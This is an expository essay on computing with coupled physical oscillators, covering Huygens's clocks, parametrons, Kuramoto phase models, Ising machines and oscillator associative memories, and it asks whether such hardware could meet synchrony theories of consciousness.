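# Physical oscillator hardware for neural computation, and whether it could meet synchrony theories of consciousness

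## Computing with devices that oscillate, and why consciousness comes into it

In an oscillator-based computer, each element has a voltage, current or magnetization that swings back and forth continuously, and information is stored in the timing of these swings relative to one another. An ordinary digital computer instead represents a bit as a high or low voltage. To compute with oscillators, engineers link many of them, start them, and wait until they settle into a steady pattern of timing. That pattern is the output, which might represent a remembered image or a good way of dividing a network into two parts.

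Engineers first built computers from oscillators in the 1950s, dropped the approach in the 1960s and came back to it in the 2010s, mainly in the hope of saving energy. Some neuroscientists have tied consciousness to groups of neurons that oscillate in step. Hardware whose parts physically oscillate in step is harder to judge under that view than a digital computer is.

### Two clocks on one beam

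In 1665 the Dutch scientist Christiaan Huygens hung two of his pendulum clocks from the same beam. After about half an hour the pendulums had the same period and swung in opposite directions. Huygens at first suspected air currents, but further experiments convinced him that the clocks were acting on each other through the beam (Willms, Kitanov and Langford, 2017, *Huygens' clocks revisited*).

A pendulum clock is an *oscillator*, a device whose state repeats in a regular cycle. Its *frequency* is the number of cycles it completes per second, in hertz. Its *phase* is how far it is through the cycle, given as an angle from 0 to 360 degrees. If the cycle begins at the left end of the swing, the phase is 180 degrees at the right end and returns to 0 (the same as 360) at the left. A running clock's phase is always changing, so it is poorly suited to storing information by itself. The difference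 between two clocks' phases can stay fixed, as it did at 180 degrees for Huygens's clocks.

*Coupling* is a physical link through which one oscillator speeds up or slows down another. Each pendulum tugged slightly at the beam, and the beam tugged at the other pendulum. Positive coupling pulls phases together, and negative coupling pushes them half a cycle apart. Oscillators that keep a constant phase difference are in *phase locking*, and *synchrony* is the case where the difference is near zero. (Physicists often say "synchronized" for both. On the narrower usage Huygens's clocks locked without being in synchrony.)

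Peña Ramirez, Olvera and colleagues (2016), in *The sympathy of two pendulum clocks*, repeated Huygens's experiment with two monumental clocks on a shared pinewood structure. Each pendulum had a 5-kilogram mass on a rod about a metre long. They started the pendulums in opposite directions, and after some 30 minutes both were swinging in the same direction at the same time. More than 100 repetitions gave the same result. A clock running alone had a frequency of 0.5003 hertz, about one full swing every two seconds, while the locked pair ran at 0.4935 hertz and lost some 47 seconds an hour. Huygens's clocks had instead settled into opposite swings. Willms and colleagues attribute such differences to the physical properties of the clocks and the beam, and calculate that Huygens's arrangement could only have settled that way.

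When Peña Ramirez and colleagues pushed one pendulum the wrong way, the pair drifted back into step. Computer designers want this property because a pattern that repairs itself can survive in a noisy device. But physically connecting oscillators does not guarantee that they will lock. Bonnin, Traversa and Bonani (2020) point out in *Coupled oscillator networks for von Neumann and non von Neumann computing* that two oscillators influence each other only if the coupling exceeds a threshold, which depends on how far apart their natural frequencies are. Adding more oscillators can also disrupt locking. In 1873, the English astronomer William Ellis noticed that two clocks on a common wooden stand kept in harmony for days, but the harmony disappeared when he tried nine.

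### Three ways of having a phase

A capacitor and an inductor wired together pass energy back and forth, so the voltage across them rises and falls. Losses would soon stop this oscillation, so Bonnin and colleagues include a component that feeds energy in during part of each cycle, much as a clock's escapement pushes its pendulum. The circuit's charge and current at a given moment determine its phase. When a resistor joins two such circuits, current flows through it whenever their voltages differ. Each circuit then alters the other's timing directly, without anything having to calculate the change.

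A clocked chip can represent phase with counters. A four-bit counter counts clock ticks from 0 to 15 and starts again, so each count stands for 22.5 degrees, and two counters whose values differ by eight are half a cycle apart. The wire that carries the counter's highest bit still has a repeating physical signal, low for eight ticks and high for the next eight. But the phase moves in jumps, and the counters do not act on each other directly. Logic gates compare the counts, compute which way each should move, and add or skip a step. A network of such units is called a digital oscillatory neural network (digital ONN), and it is not obvious whether it really oscillates.

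Finally, in a program, a phase is just a number. Peña Ramirez and colleagues built their clocks and also simulated them on a computer. They modelled the wooden structure as five beams joined at four points and replaced the escapement with a rule that applies a fixed push whenever a pendulum reaches a set angle. Nothing in the computer swings once every two seconds. The computer can simulate half an hour of clock time in a moment, or stop halfway and resume the next day, and the simulated pendulums will still lock.

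Engineers draw a similar distinction for practical reasons. In *Computing with Coupled Oscillator Networks*, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026) observe that AI models run on digital hardware while the brain is fundamentally analog. To the extent that the models reproduce brain processes, they are "merely simulating them". Allibhoy and Pasqualetti object to this because it wastes energy. They make no claim about experience, and whether the distinction matters for anything besides energy use is a separate question.

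### From tide tables to chips

Machines computed with phases before electronics existed. In 1872 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, designed a mechanical computer that traced the tidal curve of a port by combining ten astronomical components, according to the Science Museum Group's *William Thomson's Tide Predicting Machine, 1872*. Each component had a turning disk with a pin whose position set the phase and amplitude. *William Thomson's tide predicter*, from the Indian ocean centre INCOIS, describes how a steel band running round all the wheels added up their motions. Gear ratios fixed how fast each disk turned, so no disk could pull another into step, but adding waves didn't require such coupling. Digital computers made these machines obsolete in the 1960s.

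The mathematician John von Neumann proposed using the phase of an oscillation to represent a bit. He applied for a patent in 1954, and the US Patent Office granted it in December 1957, after his death. He wanted to replace vacuum tubes because each gave off several watts, so a large machine could need up to 200 kilowatts. His patent, *Non-linear capacitance or inductance switching, amplifying, and memory organs*, describes using instead a resonant circuit with a nonlinear capacitor or inductor, meaning that its capacitance or inductance changes with the signal.

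When the strong wave driving this circuit passes a threshold strength, the circuit begins to oscillate at half the wave's frequency, so each cycle of the response spans two cycles of the drive. Because the drive's cycles are identical, the response can begin on either of two successive cycles, which gives it two possible phases, 180 degrees apart. The drive favours neither phase, so a weak signal that arrives just as the drive crosses the threshold is enough to determine which one the circuit takes. The circuit then keeps that phase, even if the weak signal stops or an opposing one arrives. It therefore stores one bit and amplifies the weak signal that set it.

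The circuits perform logic by adding waves. If a circuit receives three equally strong signals, two at 0 degrees and one at 180, the one at 180 cancels one of the others. The remaining signal has a phase of 0 degrees, so the circuit takes the majority value of its inputs. Delaying a signal by half a cycle turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. *A New Concept in Computing*, a paper written to explain the patent soon after it was granted, shows that majority and negation are enough to build every logical operation.

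Eiichi Goto, a graduate student at the University of Tokyo, invented much the same element in 1954 and called it the parametron. *Parametron arcives*, from the Information Processing Society of Japan's Computer Museum, notes that von Neumann's patent resembled Goto's device, but that the parametron later received patents as an independent invention. Goto used small rings of ferrite, a magnetic ceramic, wound with wire. *Parametron, 1954*, an IEEE proposal to commemorate the invention, gives the price of a ferrite ring as 5 yen, against about 1,000 yen for a one-bit memory circuit made with vacuum tubes.

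In March 1957 the laboratories of Nippon Telegraph and Telephone completed MUSASINO-1, a computer with about 5,400 parametrons. The IEEE proposal calls Goto's own PC-1 the first parametron computer, but it dates PC-1's first calculations to 26 March 1958, a year later. The abstract of *The Parametron Digital Computer MUSASINO-1*, its builders' paper, claims almost continuous operation since the spring of 1957, whereas the IPSJ Computer Museum describes a hand-made prototype with many hardware problems that needed heavy maintenance. Both may be right if there were enough staff to keep repairing it. Junction transistors soon reached higher operating frequencies than parametrons, which had almost entirely fallen out of use by the 1960s.

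A computer whose elements physically oscillate can still be an ordinary digital computer in its logic. MUSASINO-1 represented bits as the phases of its oscillating elements, but its designers gave it the architecture of ILLIAC I, a digital computer at the University of Illinois, so that they could use that machine's library of programs.

Interest returned in the 2010s. Allibhoy and Pasqualetti link this to the slowing of Moore's law (the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years) and the rising energy use of AI. They list devices including 2014 circuits built on vanadium dioxide (a material that switches between insulator and metal), a 2016 optical machine with 100 units, and nanoscale magnetic oscillators from 2017. Bonnin and colleagues add that engineers now have many compact oscillators to choose from. Researchers have also made such networks from ordinary chip transistors. The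 review *Ising machines as hardware solvers of combinatorial optimization problems* (2022) lists graph colouring among the problems they have been used on. Graph colouring means assigning colours to the points of a network so that linked points differ.

*Oscillator-based Ising Machine* (2017) uses coupled oscillators as an Ising machine, a device built to settle into a low-energy arrangement of two-valued units that encodes the solution to an optimization problem. An oscillator's phase can take any value, so the design has to restrict it to two. The usual method is to feed in a signal at twice the oscillator's own frequency, which is close to what von Neumann and Goto did some sixty years earlier.

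### Why consciousness comes in

Brains also have rhythms. In the late twentieth century, neuroscientists including Rodolfo Llinás, Wolf Singer and Francis Crick argued that fast ones, in the gamma band from about 30 to 90 cycles per second, help bind colours, shapes and other features into one visual experience. The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2026), in *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness*, calls this link very controversial, and many neuroscientists think the rhythms are by-products of something more important. A *synchrony theory* holds that synchronized neural oscillation is necessary for consciousness or constitutes it. Synchrony alone can hardly be sufficient, since pendulum clocks can synchronize. But if a synchrony theory is right, a further question is whether a machine must have the rhythms or may merely compute them. The sensible question about oscillator hardware is therefore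 whether it could meet the theory's synchrony requirement if a digital simulation of the same phases would not.

A device may "have the rhythms" in some senses but not others. One sense is *physical realization*, in which the hardware itself has the property rather than computing numbers that describe it. A swinging voltage has a phase however anyone interprets it, but a defender of the distinction will say that a simulated pendulum's phase depends on someone reading certain bits as an angle. The counter doesn't fit clearly into either category.

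Timescale is a separate question from whether a device physically oscillates. One gamma cycle lasts about 11 to 33 milliseconds. Von Neumann expected to run his diodes at 1,000 megacycles per second or more, which is 25 million times as fast as a 40-hertz brain rhythm. Such a circuit would meet a requirement for real oscillation, but not for oscillation at the brain's pace. A program could match that pace by updating its simulated phases so that they completed exactly 40 cycles a second, even though nothing in the machine physically oscillated at that rate.

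It is also unclear whether phase must be *continuous*, able to take every value from 0 to 360 degrees, or whether it could change in steps. This requirement could apply to an oscillator's movement through its own cycle or to its phase relative to another signal. A parametron's current moves smoothly through its cycle, but once it has settled, its phase relative to the drive has only two possible values. A four-bit counter is stepped in both senses, because it goes through its cycle in sixteen steps and can differ from a neighbouring counter only by a whole number of steps. Anyone who thinks consciousness needs continuous phase has to specify which sense they mean and how fine any steps would have to be, because a program using 64-bit numbers can change a phase in steps far smaller than any brain measurement could detect.

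## How coupled oscillators fall into step

The same short equation describes how weakly linked oscillators change one another's timing, whether they are pendulum clocks, electronic circuits or firing neurons, as long as each one oscillates steadily. The equation's only variable for each oscillator is its phase.

### From a device to its phase

A clock's pendulum returns to its usual swing after any moderate disturbance. After a hard push, friction removes the extra energy, and after a slight braking, the escapement builds the swing up again. A frictionless pendulum would instead keep its new swing. If one plots the clock pendulum's position against its velocity, each full swing traces a closed loop, and the loop it returns to is called a *stable limit cycle*. *Phase reduction approach to synchronization of nonlinear oscillators* (Nakao, 2016) gives other examples, including a neuron that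 fires repeatedly under a constant current and a circuit that flashes an LED.

Oscillators often move round their loops unevenly, slowly in one part and quickly in another, so Nakao defines phase by time instead of position. If a cycle takes 10 milliseconds, the phase is 90 degrees at 2.5 milliseconds after the starting point, wherever on the loop the oscillator is. An oscillator that has been pushed off its loop has the same phase as the undisturbed oscillator it will eventually coincide with. One can measure this phase by letting the disturbed oscillator recover and timing when it next passes the starting point.

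A small kick can shift an oscillator's phase by an amount that depends on when the kick arrives. In the simplest case, the oscillator travels anticlockwise around a circle at constant speed, and its phase is its angle. Suppose a kick moves it to the right by a tenth of the circle's radius. At 0 degrees, the rightmost point, the kick pushes the oscillator straight outward, which changes its amplitude temporarily but leaves its phase unchanged. At 90 degrees, the top of the circle, the same kick delays the oscillator by 5.7 degrees, and at 270 degrees it advances it by 5.7 degrees. The *phase response curve* gives the shift for a kick at each phase. For this oscillator, the curve is −sin θ multiplied by the size of the kick, where θ is the phase.

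Now let the kicks come from a second oscillator as a weak, continuous signal proportional to cos θ₂. The first oscillator's phase shifts at a rate proportional to −sin θ₁ cos θ₂, which a standard identity turns into

½ sin(θ₂ − θ₁) − ½ sin(θ₁ + θ₂).

The second term swings between positive and negative twice per cycle, so its effect cancels out. The first term depends on the phase difference, which hardly changes during one cycle, so its effect accumulates. This leaves a push that depends only on the phase difference. The procedure, called *phase reduction*, needs weak coupling so that each oscillator stays close to its loop and the phase difference changes slowly enough for the averaging to work.

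Arthur Winfree formulated a phase model for populations of biological oscillators in the 1960s, and in the 1970s Yoshiki Kuramoto proposed a version that he could solve. The *Kuramoto model* is the best-known phase equation:

dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

Here θᵢ is the phase of oscillator i, and dθᵢ/dt is the rate at which it advances. The natural frequency ωᵢ is the rate at which it would advance without coupling. Jᵢⱼ is how strongly oscillator j acts on oscillator i, and Σⱼ sums the effects of all the other oscillators. In Kuramoto's original setting, every oscillator acted equally on every other, and the natural frequencies followed a bell curve.

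When J is positive, an oscillator that lags behind its neighbour speeds up and one that leads slows down, so the coupling is positive. A negative J gives negative coupling. Some papers reverse the sign, such as *General Oscillator-Based Ising Machine Models with Phase-Amplitude Dynamics and Polynomial Interactions* (Sun, Burns and Huang, 2025), where a positive J pushes phases apart. *Leveraging phase model reduction and equilibrium propagation for neuromorphic design optimization* (Gemo, Bonnin and Corinto, 2026) gives a phase equation whose sign conflicts with that of its energy function. The energy function is probably correct, since the circuits are joined by resistors, which pull voltages together.

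The equation doesn't refer to any material. Allibhoy and Pasqualetti regard this as its great advantage, because a designer can work out a computation in terms of phases and then choose a device to run it. For the same reason, the equation can't show whether a simulation lacks something that the hardware has. A program that solves the equation step by step satisfies it as well as a circuit does, apart from rounding error. The program leaves out the rest of the device's state, and as Nakao notes, one cannot recover the full state from the phase.

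### Two oscillators with numbers

Suppose two oscillators act on each other with equal strength K. Let ψ (psi) be the phase of the first minus the phase of the second, and let Δω (delta-omega) be the difference between their natural frequencies, with the first the faster. Subtracting one phase equation from the other gives

dψ/dt = Δω − 2K sin ψ.

The factor of 2 appears because the first oscillator slows down while the second speeds up. The pair locks when ψ stops changing, which requires sin ψ = Δω/(2K). A sine cannot exceed 1, so two oscillators, such as clocks on a beam, can lock only if their mismatch Δω is at most 2K.

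If one oscillator runs at 101 megahertz, another at 100, and the coupling strength K is 1 megahertz, then sin ψ is 0.5 and the pair locks with the faster oscillator 30 degrees ahead. (The factors of 2π cancel because K and the frequency mismatch Δω are both in cycles per second.) The coupling slows the faster oscillator by half a megahertz and speeds up the slower one by the same amount, so both run at 100.5 megahertz. The sine of 150 degrees is also 0.5, but that state is unstable, and the slightest disturbance sends the pair towards 30 degrees. The 30-degree state is stable, and a small deviation from it shrinks to about a third of its size in 0.09 microseconds, or roughly nine cycles.

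With K at 0.4 megahertz, the coupling can offset at most 0.8 megahertz of the 1 megahertz frequency difference, so the faster oscillator keeps pulling ahead. It gains a full cycle every 1.7 microseconds, a beat frequency of √(1² − 0.8²) = 0.6 megahertz, compared with every microsecond without coupling. When it is about 90 degrees ahead, the coupling nearly cancels the frequency difference and ψ grows at only 0.2 megahertz, whereas around 270 degrees ψ grows at 1.8 megahertz. A short recording made near 90 degrees could therefore look like phase locking even though the pair never locks.

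If the influence runs only one way, the factor of 2 disappears and the oscillator locks when the mismatch is at most K. Engineers call this locking to an outside periodic signal *injection locking*. *Delayed Coupling Restores Ising Phase Dynamics in Physical Oscillator Networks* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) traces the phase description of such circuits to Adler's 1946 study of locking, about three decades before Kuramoto's model.

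### Why the phases run downhill

Now take any number of identical oscillators with symmetric coupling, so that Jᵢⱼ equals Jⱼᵢ. Since they share one natural frequency, we can subtract it and measure each phase relative to a reference that runs at that frequency. Call these relative phases φᵢ and define

E = −Σ Jᵢⱼ cos(φᵢ − φⱼ),

where the sum counts each coupled pair once. With positive J, a pair contributes −J when it is in step and +J when it is half a cycle apart. The phase equation then becomes

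dφᵢ/dt = −∂E/∂φᵢ.

Each phase moves in the direction that lowers E, and moves faster where the slope is steeper. E falls at a rate equal to the sum of the squares of all the phases' speeds, so it can never rise, and it stops falling only when every phase has stopped moving relative to the reference. E is an "energy" only in this mathematical sense, and the oscillators keep drawing power after E has reached its minimum.

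This is why the network can compute. A designer chooses the couplings so that arrangements with low E represent good answers, then lets the network run. For example, the problem might be to split four points, linked in a ring, into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. If each point is an oscillator and each link has a coupling of −1, the lowest possible E is −4, which the oscillators reach when their phases alternate between 0 and 180 degrees round the ring. The points at 0 degrees form one group and the points at 180 degrees form the other, so all four links run between the groups.

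Three points in a triangle are harder, since three oscillators cannot all be half a cycle apart. Phases of 0, 0 and 180 degrees give an E of −1, but phases of 0, 120 and 240 degrees give a lower E of −1.5. The network therefore settles at three different phases, which do not divide the points into two groups. The usual remedy is the double-frequency signal that holds each oscillator to one of two phases. *An Electronic Ising Machine* (2025) uses it in an eight-oscillator circuit.

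Running downhill may also miss the best answer, because the network can stop in a valley that is not the deepest. Some noise can help it escape. Allibhoy and Pasqualetti give the standard result that if random disturbances of constant strength act on every phase, then in the long run the probability of finding the network in a given arrangement falls exponentially with that arrangement's E. Weaker noise favors low-energy arrangements more strongly, but the network also takes longer to leave a poor valley.

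The argument depends on the coupling being symmetric. If the coupling pulls oscillator 1 towards oscillator 2 but pushes 2 away from 1 equally hard, both phases advance at the same speed and the gap between them stays constant. Both keep moving ahead of the reference forever, so they cannot be descending towards a minimum of any energy function.

Unequal natural frequencies tilt the landscape. For two oscillators, ψ moves downhill on the curve −Δω ψ − 2K cos ψ. If the mismatch Δω is less than 2K, the curve has valleys and ψ settles in one. If it is more than 2K, there are no valleys and ψ slides down indefinitely, which is the drifting case above. Manufactured devices always differ a little, so mismatch is one of the limits on network size.

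### Where the phase equation fails

Gemo and colleagues judge whether the coupling is weak enough by comparing it with how strongly the limit cycle pulls the oscillator back after a disturbance. The cycle's *Floquet multipliers* measure this pull by giving the fraction of a small deviation that is left after one full cycle. A multiplier near 0 means that the oscillator returns almost at once, and a multiplier near 1 means that it hardly returns at all. Gemo and colleagues argue that electronic oscillators generally have very stable cycles and synchronize at couplings far too small to upset them, which seems plausible. They add that no limit cycle broke down in their simulations, but this is poor evidence, because the simulations solved the reduced phase equation, which contains no amplitude and so has no cycle to break. The simulations would keep producing a phase even if the coupling were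 strong enough to stop a real device from oscillating.

Problems begin well before that point. *Physical and emergent nonpairwise interactions in oscillator networks* (Muolo, Nakao and Bick, 2026) derives the next level of approximation for three oscillators of the circular kind described above. Although each physical link joins only two oscillators, the more accurate phase equation contains terms that depend on all three phases at once. These terms arise because coupling changes amplitudes as well as phases. Oscillator 3 slightly changes how widely oscillator 2 swings, which changes how hard oscillator 2 pushes on oscillator 1. Oscillator 3 also changes the amplitude of oscillator 1, and a wider swing is harder to shift in phase.

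These extra terms grow with the ratio of the coupling strength to the rate at which the amplitude recovers. If all the couplings are equal and a tenth of the recovery rate, the extra terms are 5 or 10 percent as strong as the ordinary ones, which is often tolerable. They matter more in networks whose ordinary terms cancel, because they then determine what the network does. *Phase Reduction of Limit Cycle Oscillators* (Gebrezabher, 2025) gives this case as a second limit of the standard method, besides strong coupling. Muolo and colleagues propose building in three-way links that oppose some of the unwanted terms, so that the hardware behaves more like the simple equation.

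In other recent work, Gemo and colleagues keep the amplitude in the model from the start. They derive two equations for each oscillator, one for its phase and one for its distance from the limit cycle. The equations are exact near the cycle but no easier to solve than the original circuit equations, so their main use is to check how much a phase-only model gets wrong.

Sun and colleagues wanted a model that includes amplitude and whose energy still decreases over time. They represent each oscillator by a complex number, whose length is the amplitude and whose angle is the phase. An earlier model of this kind had a complex-valued "energy" that did not fall steadily. The energy in their model is a real number that can only fall, at least without noise and with equal natural frequencies, and it reduces to the phase-only energy when all amplitudes are equal. In simulations on 1,700 logic puzzles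 with 20 to 150 true-or-false variables, their model solved a larger share than the earlier one. They did not compare it with a phase-only model on the same puzzles, so the result does not show how much is lost by ignoring amplitude. They expect the loss to matter for magnetic nano-oscillators, where amplitude and phase affect each other strongly.

Delay is a separate problem because it arises even when coupling is weak. By the time a signal arrives, the phase of the oscillator that sent it has changed. At 100 megahertz a cycle lasts 10 nanoseconds, so a 5-nanosecond delay is half a cycle, enough to make a coupling that should pull phases together push them apart.

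Cheng and colleagues found that a delay can also be useful. The sine in the Kuramoto model is an *odd* function, meaning that the push changes sign when the phase difference does, so the link speeds up one oscillator as much as it slows down the other. In real devices the push generally also has an *even* part, which speeds up or slows down both oscillators together. The pendulum clocks of Peña Ramirez and colleagues may be an example. They ran more slowly locked than alone, whereas sine coupling would leave two identical clocks in step at their original frequency. However, the pendulums were heavy and shared a moving structure, so the coupling may have been too strong for the phase equation. In a larger network, an even part generally means that the phases have no energy function to descend, even if every coupling has the right strength.

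A delay changes the balance between the odd and even parts, so Cheng and colleagues calculated the delay that makes the even part smallest. For seven oscillator designs, the prediction agreed well with the best delay found from the devices' waveforms and phase responses. They then simulated circuits of nine oscillators, wired in four patterns, on the problem of cutting as many links as possible. The results were best in a broad range around the predicted delay and much worse outside it. A fixed delay usually cannot remove the even part completely, because the waveform contains components at several multiples of the basic frequency and the delay shifts each by a different angle. Cheng and colleagues show that a periodically varying delay could do so in principle, but they leave building a circuit for it to later work.

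Finally, every physical device is noisy. In the example that locked at 30 degrees, a large enough disturbance can push the phase difference past 150 degrees, and the faster oscillator then gains a whole cycle before the pair locks again. Allibhoy and Pasqualetti represent such disturbances by adding a random term to the phase equation. Noise can also create synchrony. Nakao reviews cases in which uncoupled oscillators fall into step because they all receive the same random signal, so synchrony alone does not show that oscillators are coupled.

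## Storing and recalling patterns in oscillator phases

An *associative memory* returns the stored pattern that most resembles its input, so it can recover a clean image from a smudged one. Ordinary computer memory finds items by address, and one wrong digit in the address returns an unrelated item. Coupled oscillators can work as an associative memory if the designer chooses couplings that make each stored pattern a minimum of the network's energy function. A network that starts from a damaged copy of a pattern will then usually settle into the original. John Hopfield proposed this kind of recall in 1982 for networks of two-valued units. In the oscillator version, a phase of 0 degrees represents +1 and a phase of 180 degrees represents −1.

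### The Hebbian rule

The usual recipe for the couplings takes its name from Donald Hebb, who suggested in 1949 that the connection between two neurons strengthens when they are active together. For N oscillators and M patterns it is

Jᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σₘ ξᵢᵐ ξⱼᵐ,

where ξᵢᵐ is the value (+1 or −1) of oscillator i in pattern m. A pattern in which two oscillators have the same value adds 1/N to the coupling between them, and a pattern in which they differ subtracts 1/N.

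Suppose a designer wants four oscillators to store the phases (0, 0, 180, 180). The rule gives a coupling of +1/4 between oscillators 1 and 2 and between 3 and 4, and −1/4 for the other four pairs. Now start the network with oscillator 2 at 170 degrees, almost the opposite of its stored value. Its phase changes at a rate of

¼ sin(0° − 170°) − ¼ sin(180° − 170°) − ¼ sin(180° − 170°) = −¾ sin 10° ≈ −0.13

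radians per unit of time, or about 7.5 degrees. The minus sign means that the phase moves back towards 0, and all three of the other oscillators push it that way.

Those three oscillators also move, each advancing at about 0.04 radians per unit of time, so the gap between oscillators 1 and 2 closes at 0.17. The gap narrows to 90 degrees after 2.4 units of time and to 10 degrees after 4.9. The network comes to rest at 42.5, 42.5, 222.5 and 222.5 degrees, which is the stored pattern turned by 42.5 degrees. Only phase differences affect the couplings, so a turned copy counts as the same pattern, including the pattern's negative, which is turned by 180 degrees. If oscillator 2 had started at exactly 180 degrees, every sine would have been zero and it would have stayed there, though in a real device noise would soon dislodge it.

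Storing a second pattern, (0, 180, 0, 180), in the same four oscillators cancels four of the six couplings to zero, which leaves −1/2 between oscillators 1 and 4 and −1/2 between 2 and 3. Each of these pairs settles half a cycle apart, but nothing fixes one pair's phases relative to the other's. Both stored patterns have the lowest possible energy, and so does every arrangement in between, such as (0, 90, 270, 180). Heger and Krischer (2016), in *A robust autoassociative memory with coupled networks of Kuramoto-type oscillators*, describe this as a general flaw of the original design. The network first settles close to the right pattern, and then noise and manufacturing errors slowly move it away through states of equal energy.

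One remedy is an extra coupling proportional to sin 2(φⱼ − φᵢ). It pulls two oscillators into step or half a cycle apart, whichever is closer, much as the double-frequency signal does in an Ising machine. In the four-oscillator example, it raises the energy of the arrangements between the two stored patterns, leaving the patterns as separate energy minima.

### How many patterns fit

Each added pattern changes the couplings that store the others, so patterns interfere. A Hopfield network of N two-valued units can hold up to about 0.138N random patterns if small errors in recall are acceptable. For Kuramoto oscillators with Hebbian couplings, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti give a limit of 0.042N, less than a third as many. Both figures are for very large networks. In a simulation with 2,000 oscillators, recall was accurate below the limit of about 84 patterns and got worse above it.

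Even below the capacity limit, a network storing more than two random patterns recalls them with small errors, because the exact patterns are unstable and the phases settle near them. This is probably part of why the capacity is lower than with binary units. A little interference does not change a unit that can only be +1 or −1, but it can shift an oscillator's phase by a few degrees, which makes its influence on its neighbours less accurate.

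The extra coupling also helps here. With coupling of strength ε, a network of N oscillators can hold 2ε²N/log N patterns without error, compared with N/(4 log N) for Hopfield's network. At ε = 0.25 that is half of Hopfield's number, or about 18 patterns for 1,000 oscillators. Allibhoy and Pasqualetti sampled simulated networks of that size with 10 stored patterns and found that, at this strength, almost only the stored patterns were stable. A larger ε raises the capacity, but if ε is too large, damaged patterns also become stable and the network stops correcting them.

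Oscillator networks can recall patterns without a link between every pair of oscillators. *Chaotic Oscillator Networks for Classification Tasks* (2026) describes recall in Kuramoto networks with random or "small-world" wiring (mostly local links and a few long ones), provided that enough links remain to store the patterns. Large images still need many links, however. Allibhoy and Pasqualetti simulate a network that cleans up a noisy image of 250 by 250 pixels, with one oscillator per pixel. Connecting every pair of oscillators in a circuit of that size would take almost two billion links.

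### One shared conductor

In their patent *Oscillatary neurocomputers with dynamic connectivity*, based on their 1999 paper in *Physical Review Letters*, Hoppensteadt and Izhikevich propose replacing the separate links with a single conductor shared by all the oscillators. Each of the N oscillators then needs one connection instead of one for every other oscillator. The difficulty is making the shared conductor act as though it contained a different coupling for each pair.

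Their solution gives every oscillator its own frequency. If two frequencies are far enough apart, the pair drifts, and the push between the oscillators keeps changing sign and averages to nothing. Now let an outside signal vary the strength of the shared coupling, and let that signal contain a tone at exactly the difference between the two frequencies. The coupling then reverses at the same rate as the push, so the pushes add up. Multiplying the two gives

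cos(Δt) sin(Δt + φ) = ½ sin φ + ½ sin(2Δt + φ),

where Δ is the frequency difference, t is time and φ is the gap between the two phases once the steady advance of each oscillator has been subtracted. The last term averages out, and what remains is the ordinary Kuramoto push. The tone's amplitude sets the coupling strength, and turning the tone upside down makes the coupling negative.

The signal can carry one tone for each pair of oscillators at once. For example, four oscillators at 100, 101, 104 and 106 kilohertz have six frequency differences of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 kilohertz. To store the phase pattern (0, 0, 180, 180), the signal needs upright tones at 1 and 2 kilohertz, which link oscillators 1 and 2 and oscillators 3 and 4, and inverted tones at 3, 4, 5 and 6 kilohertz for the other pairs.

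To recall a pattern, the operator first sends a signal whose tones encode only the damaged pattern, and the phases settle into it. The operator then switches to the Hebbian signal for all the stored patterns, and the phases move to the nearest one. Hoppensteadt and Izhikevich simulated this with 60 oscillators, which recalled images of the digits 0, 1 and 2.

In this machine, an oscillator's phase is how far it runs ahead of or behind its own steady schedule, as a train might be three minutes late. Two oscillators that both store a 0 run at different frequencies, so the angle between their actual signals keeps changing. They are therefore not phase-locked as defined earlier, and a synchrony theory that requires neurons to fire in step might not count them as synchronized.

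### What the frequencies have to satisfy

The scheme works only if no two pairs of oscillators have the same frequency difference. With oscillators at 100, 101, 102 and 103 kilohertz, a 1-kilohertz tone would give three pairs the same coupling, but the pattern (0, 0, 180, 180) needs two of those couplings to be positive and one negative.

The patent's bench circuit had five oscillators with frequencies in the ratio 1:2:3:4:5. A tone at 2 linked oscillators 1, 3 and 5 into one group and 2 and 4 into another. A tone at 3 linked 1 with 4 and 2 with 5, and left 3 on its own. The circuit showed that an outside signal can switch links on and off, but it could not have stored arbitrary patterns, because one tone could link several pairs at once. The patent also reports that a tone at 1 produced no communication at all, which is puzzling because it should have linked every neighbouring pair.

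A set of frequencies with no repeated difference corresponds to a *Golomb ruler*, a ruler on which no two pairs of marks are the same distance apart. The frequencies in the four-oscillator example come from the ruler with marks at 0, 1, 4 and 6. Such rulers get long quickly as marks are added. The simulations in Hölzel and Krischer's *Pattern recognition with simple oscillating circuits* (2011) used rulers 34 units long for 8 marks, 177 for 16 and 3,019 for 60. If the oscillators have to share a fixed range of frequencies, adding more brings the closest two closer together, and each oscillator's frequency error must be smaller than that gap. Hölzel and Krischer estimate the permitted error for N oscillators at roughly one part in N², which is one part in 3,600 for 60 oscillators and one in a million for 1,000.

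The scheme saves wires but requires precision, and the outside signal still contains a tone for every pair of oscillators, or 1,770 tones for 60 of them. Recall must also be slower in larger networks, because the averaging works only if the coupling changes the phases slowly compared with the beats between neighbouring frequencies.

### Eight oscillators on a bench

Hölzel and Krischer built the first physical version from eight electronic oscillators running at 28 to 73 kilohertz. Each had a coil, a capacitor, and a tunnel diode that replaced lost energy. All eight shared one path to ground through a variable resistance, which a desktop computer adjusted according to the coupling signal. An added circuit let the shared resistance range from −30 to +30 ohms, so the coupling could push phases apart or pull them together.

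They first checked that the shared signal could control individual phases. Every 0.2 seconds they changed the signal to encode a pattern that differed in one position, and the corresponding oscillator shifted by half a cycle within 0.1 seconds. This is slow for the circuit, whose slowest oscillator completes 2,800 cycles in that time.

For the recall test they chose three patterns of eight values, any two of which matched in exactly four positions. They took one pattern, flipped a different value in each of eight trials, and let the network correct it. The network succeeded in seven trials, typically in about 0.05 seconds, and in the eighth the wrong value did not change. In the successful trials, the phases later drifted away from the pattern. Hölzel and Krischer point out that reading the result takes at most one cycle of the slowest oscillator, so the drift need not matter if the computer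 reads promptly.

They suspected inaccurate frequencies and tested this in simulation. With eight oscillators, recall worked when the frequencies in the coupling signal were within one part in 100,000 of the true ones, failed occasionally at about that level, and broke down above one part in 10,000. In the experiment, they had measured each frequency by counting cycles for one second, which can be wrong by about one hertz. At 28 to 73 kilohertz, that is an error of one to four parts in 100,000, about where the simulated network began to fail. The frequencies also drifted with temperature, so occasional failures were to be expected.

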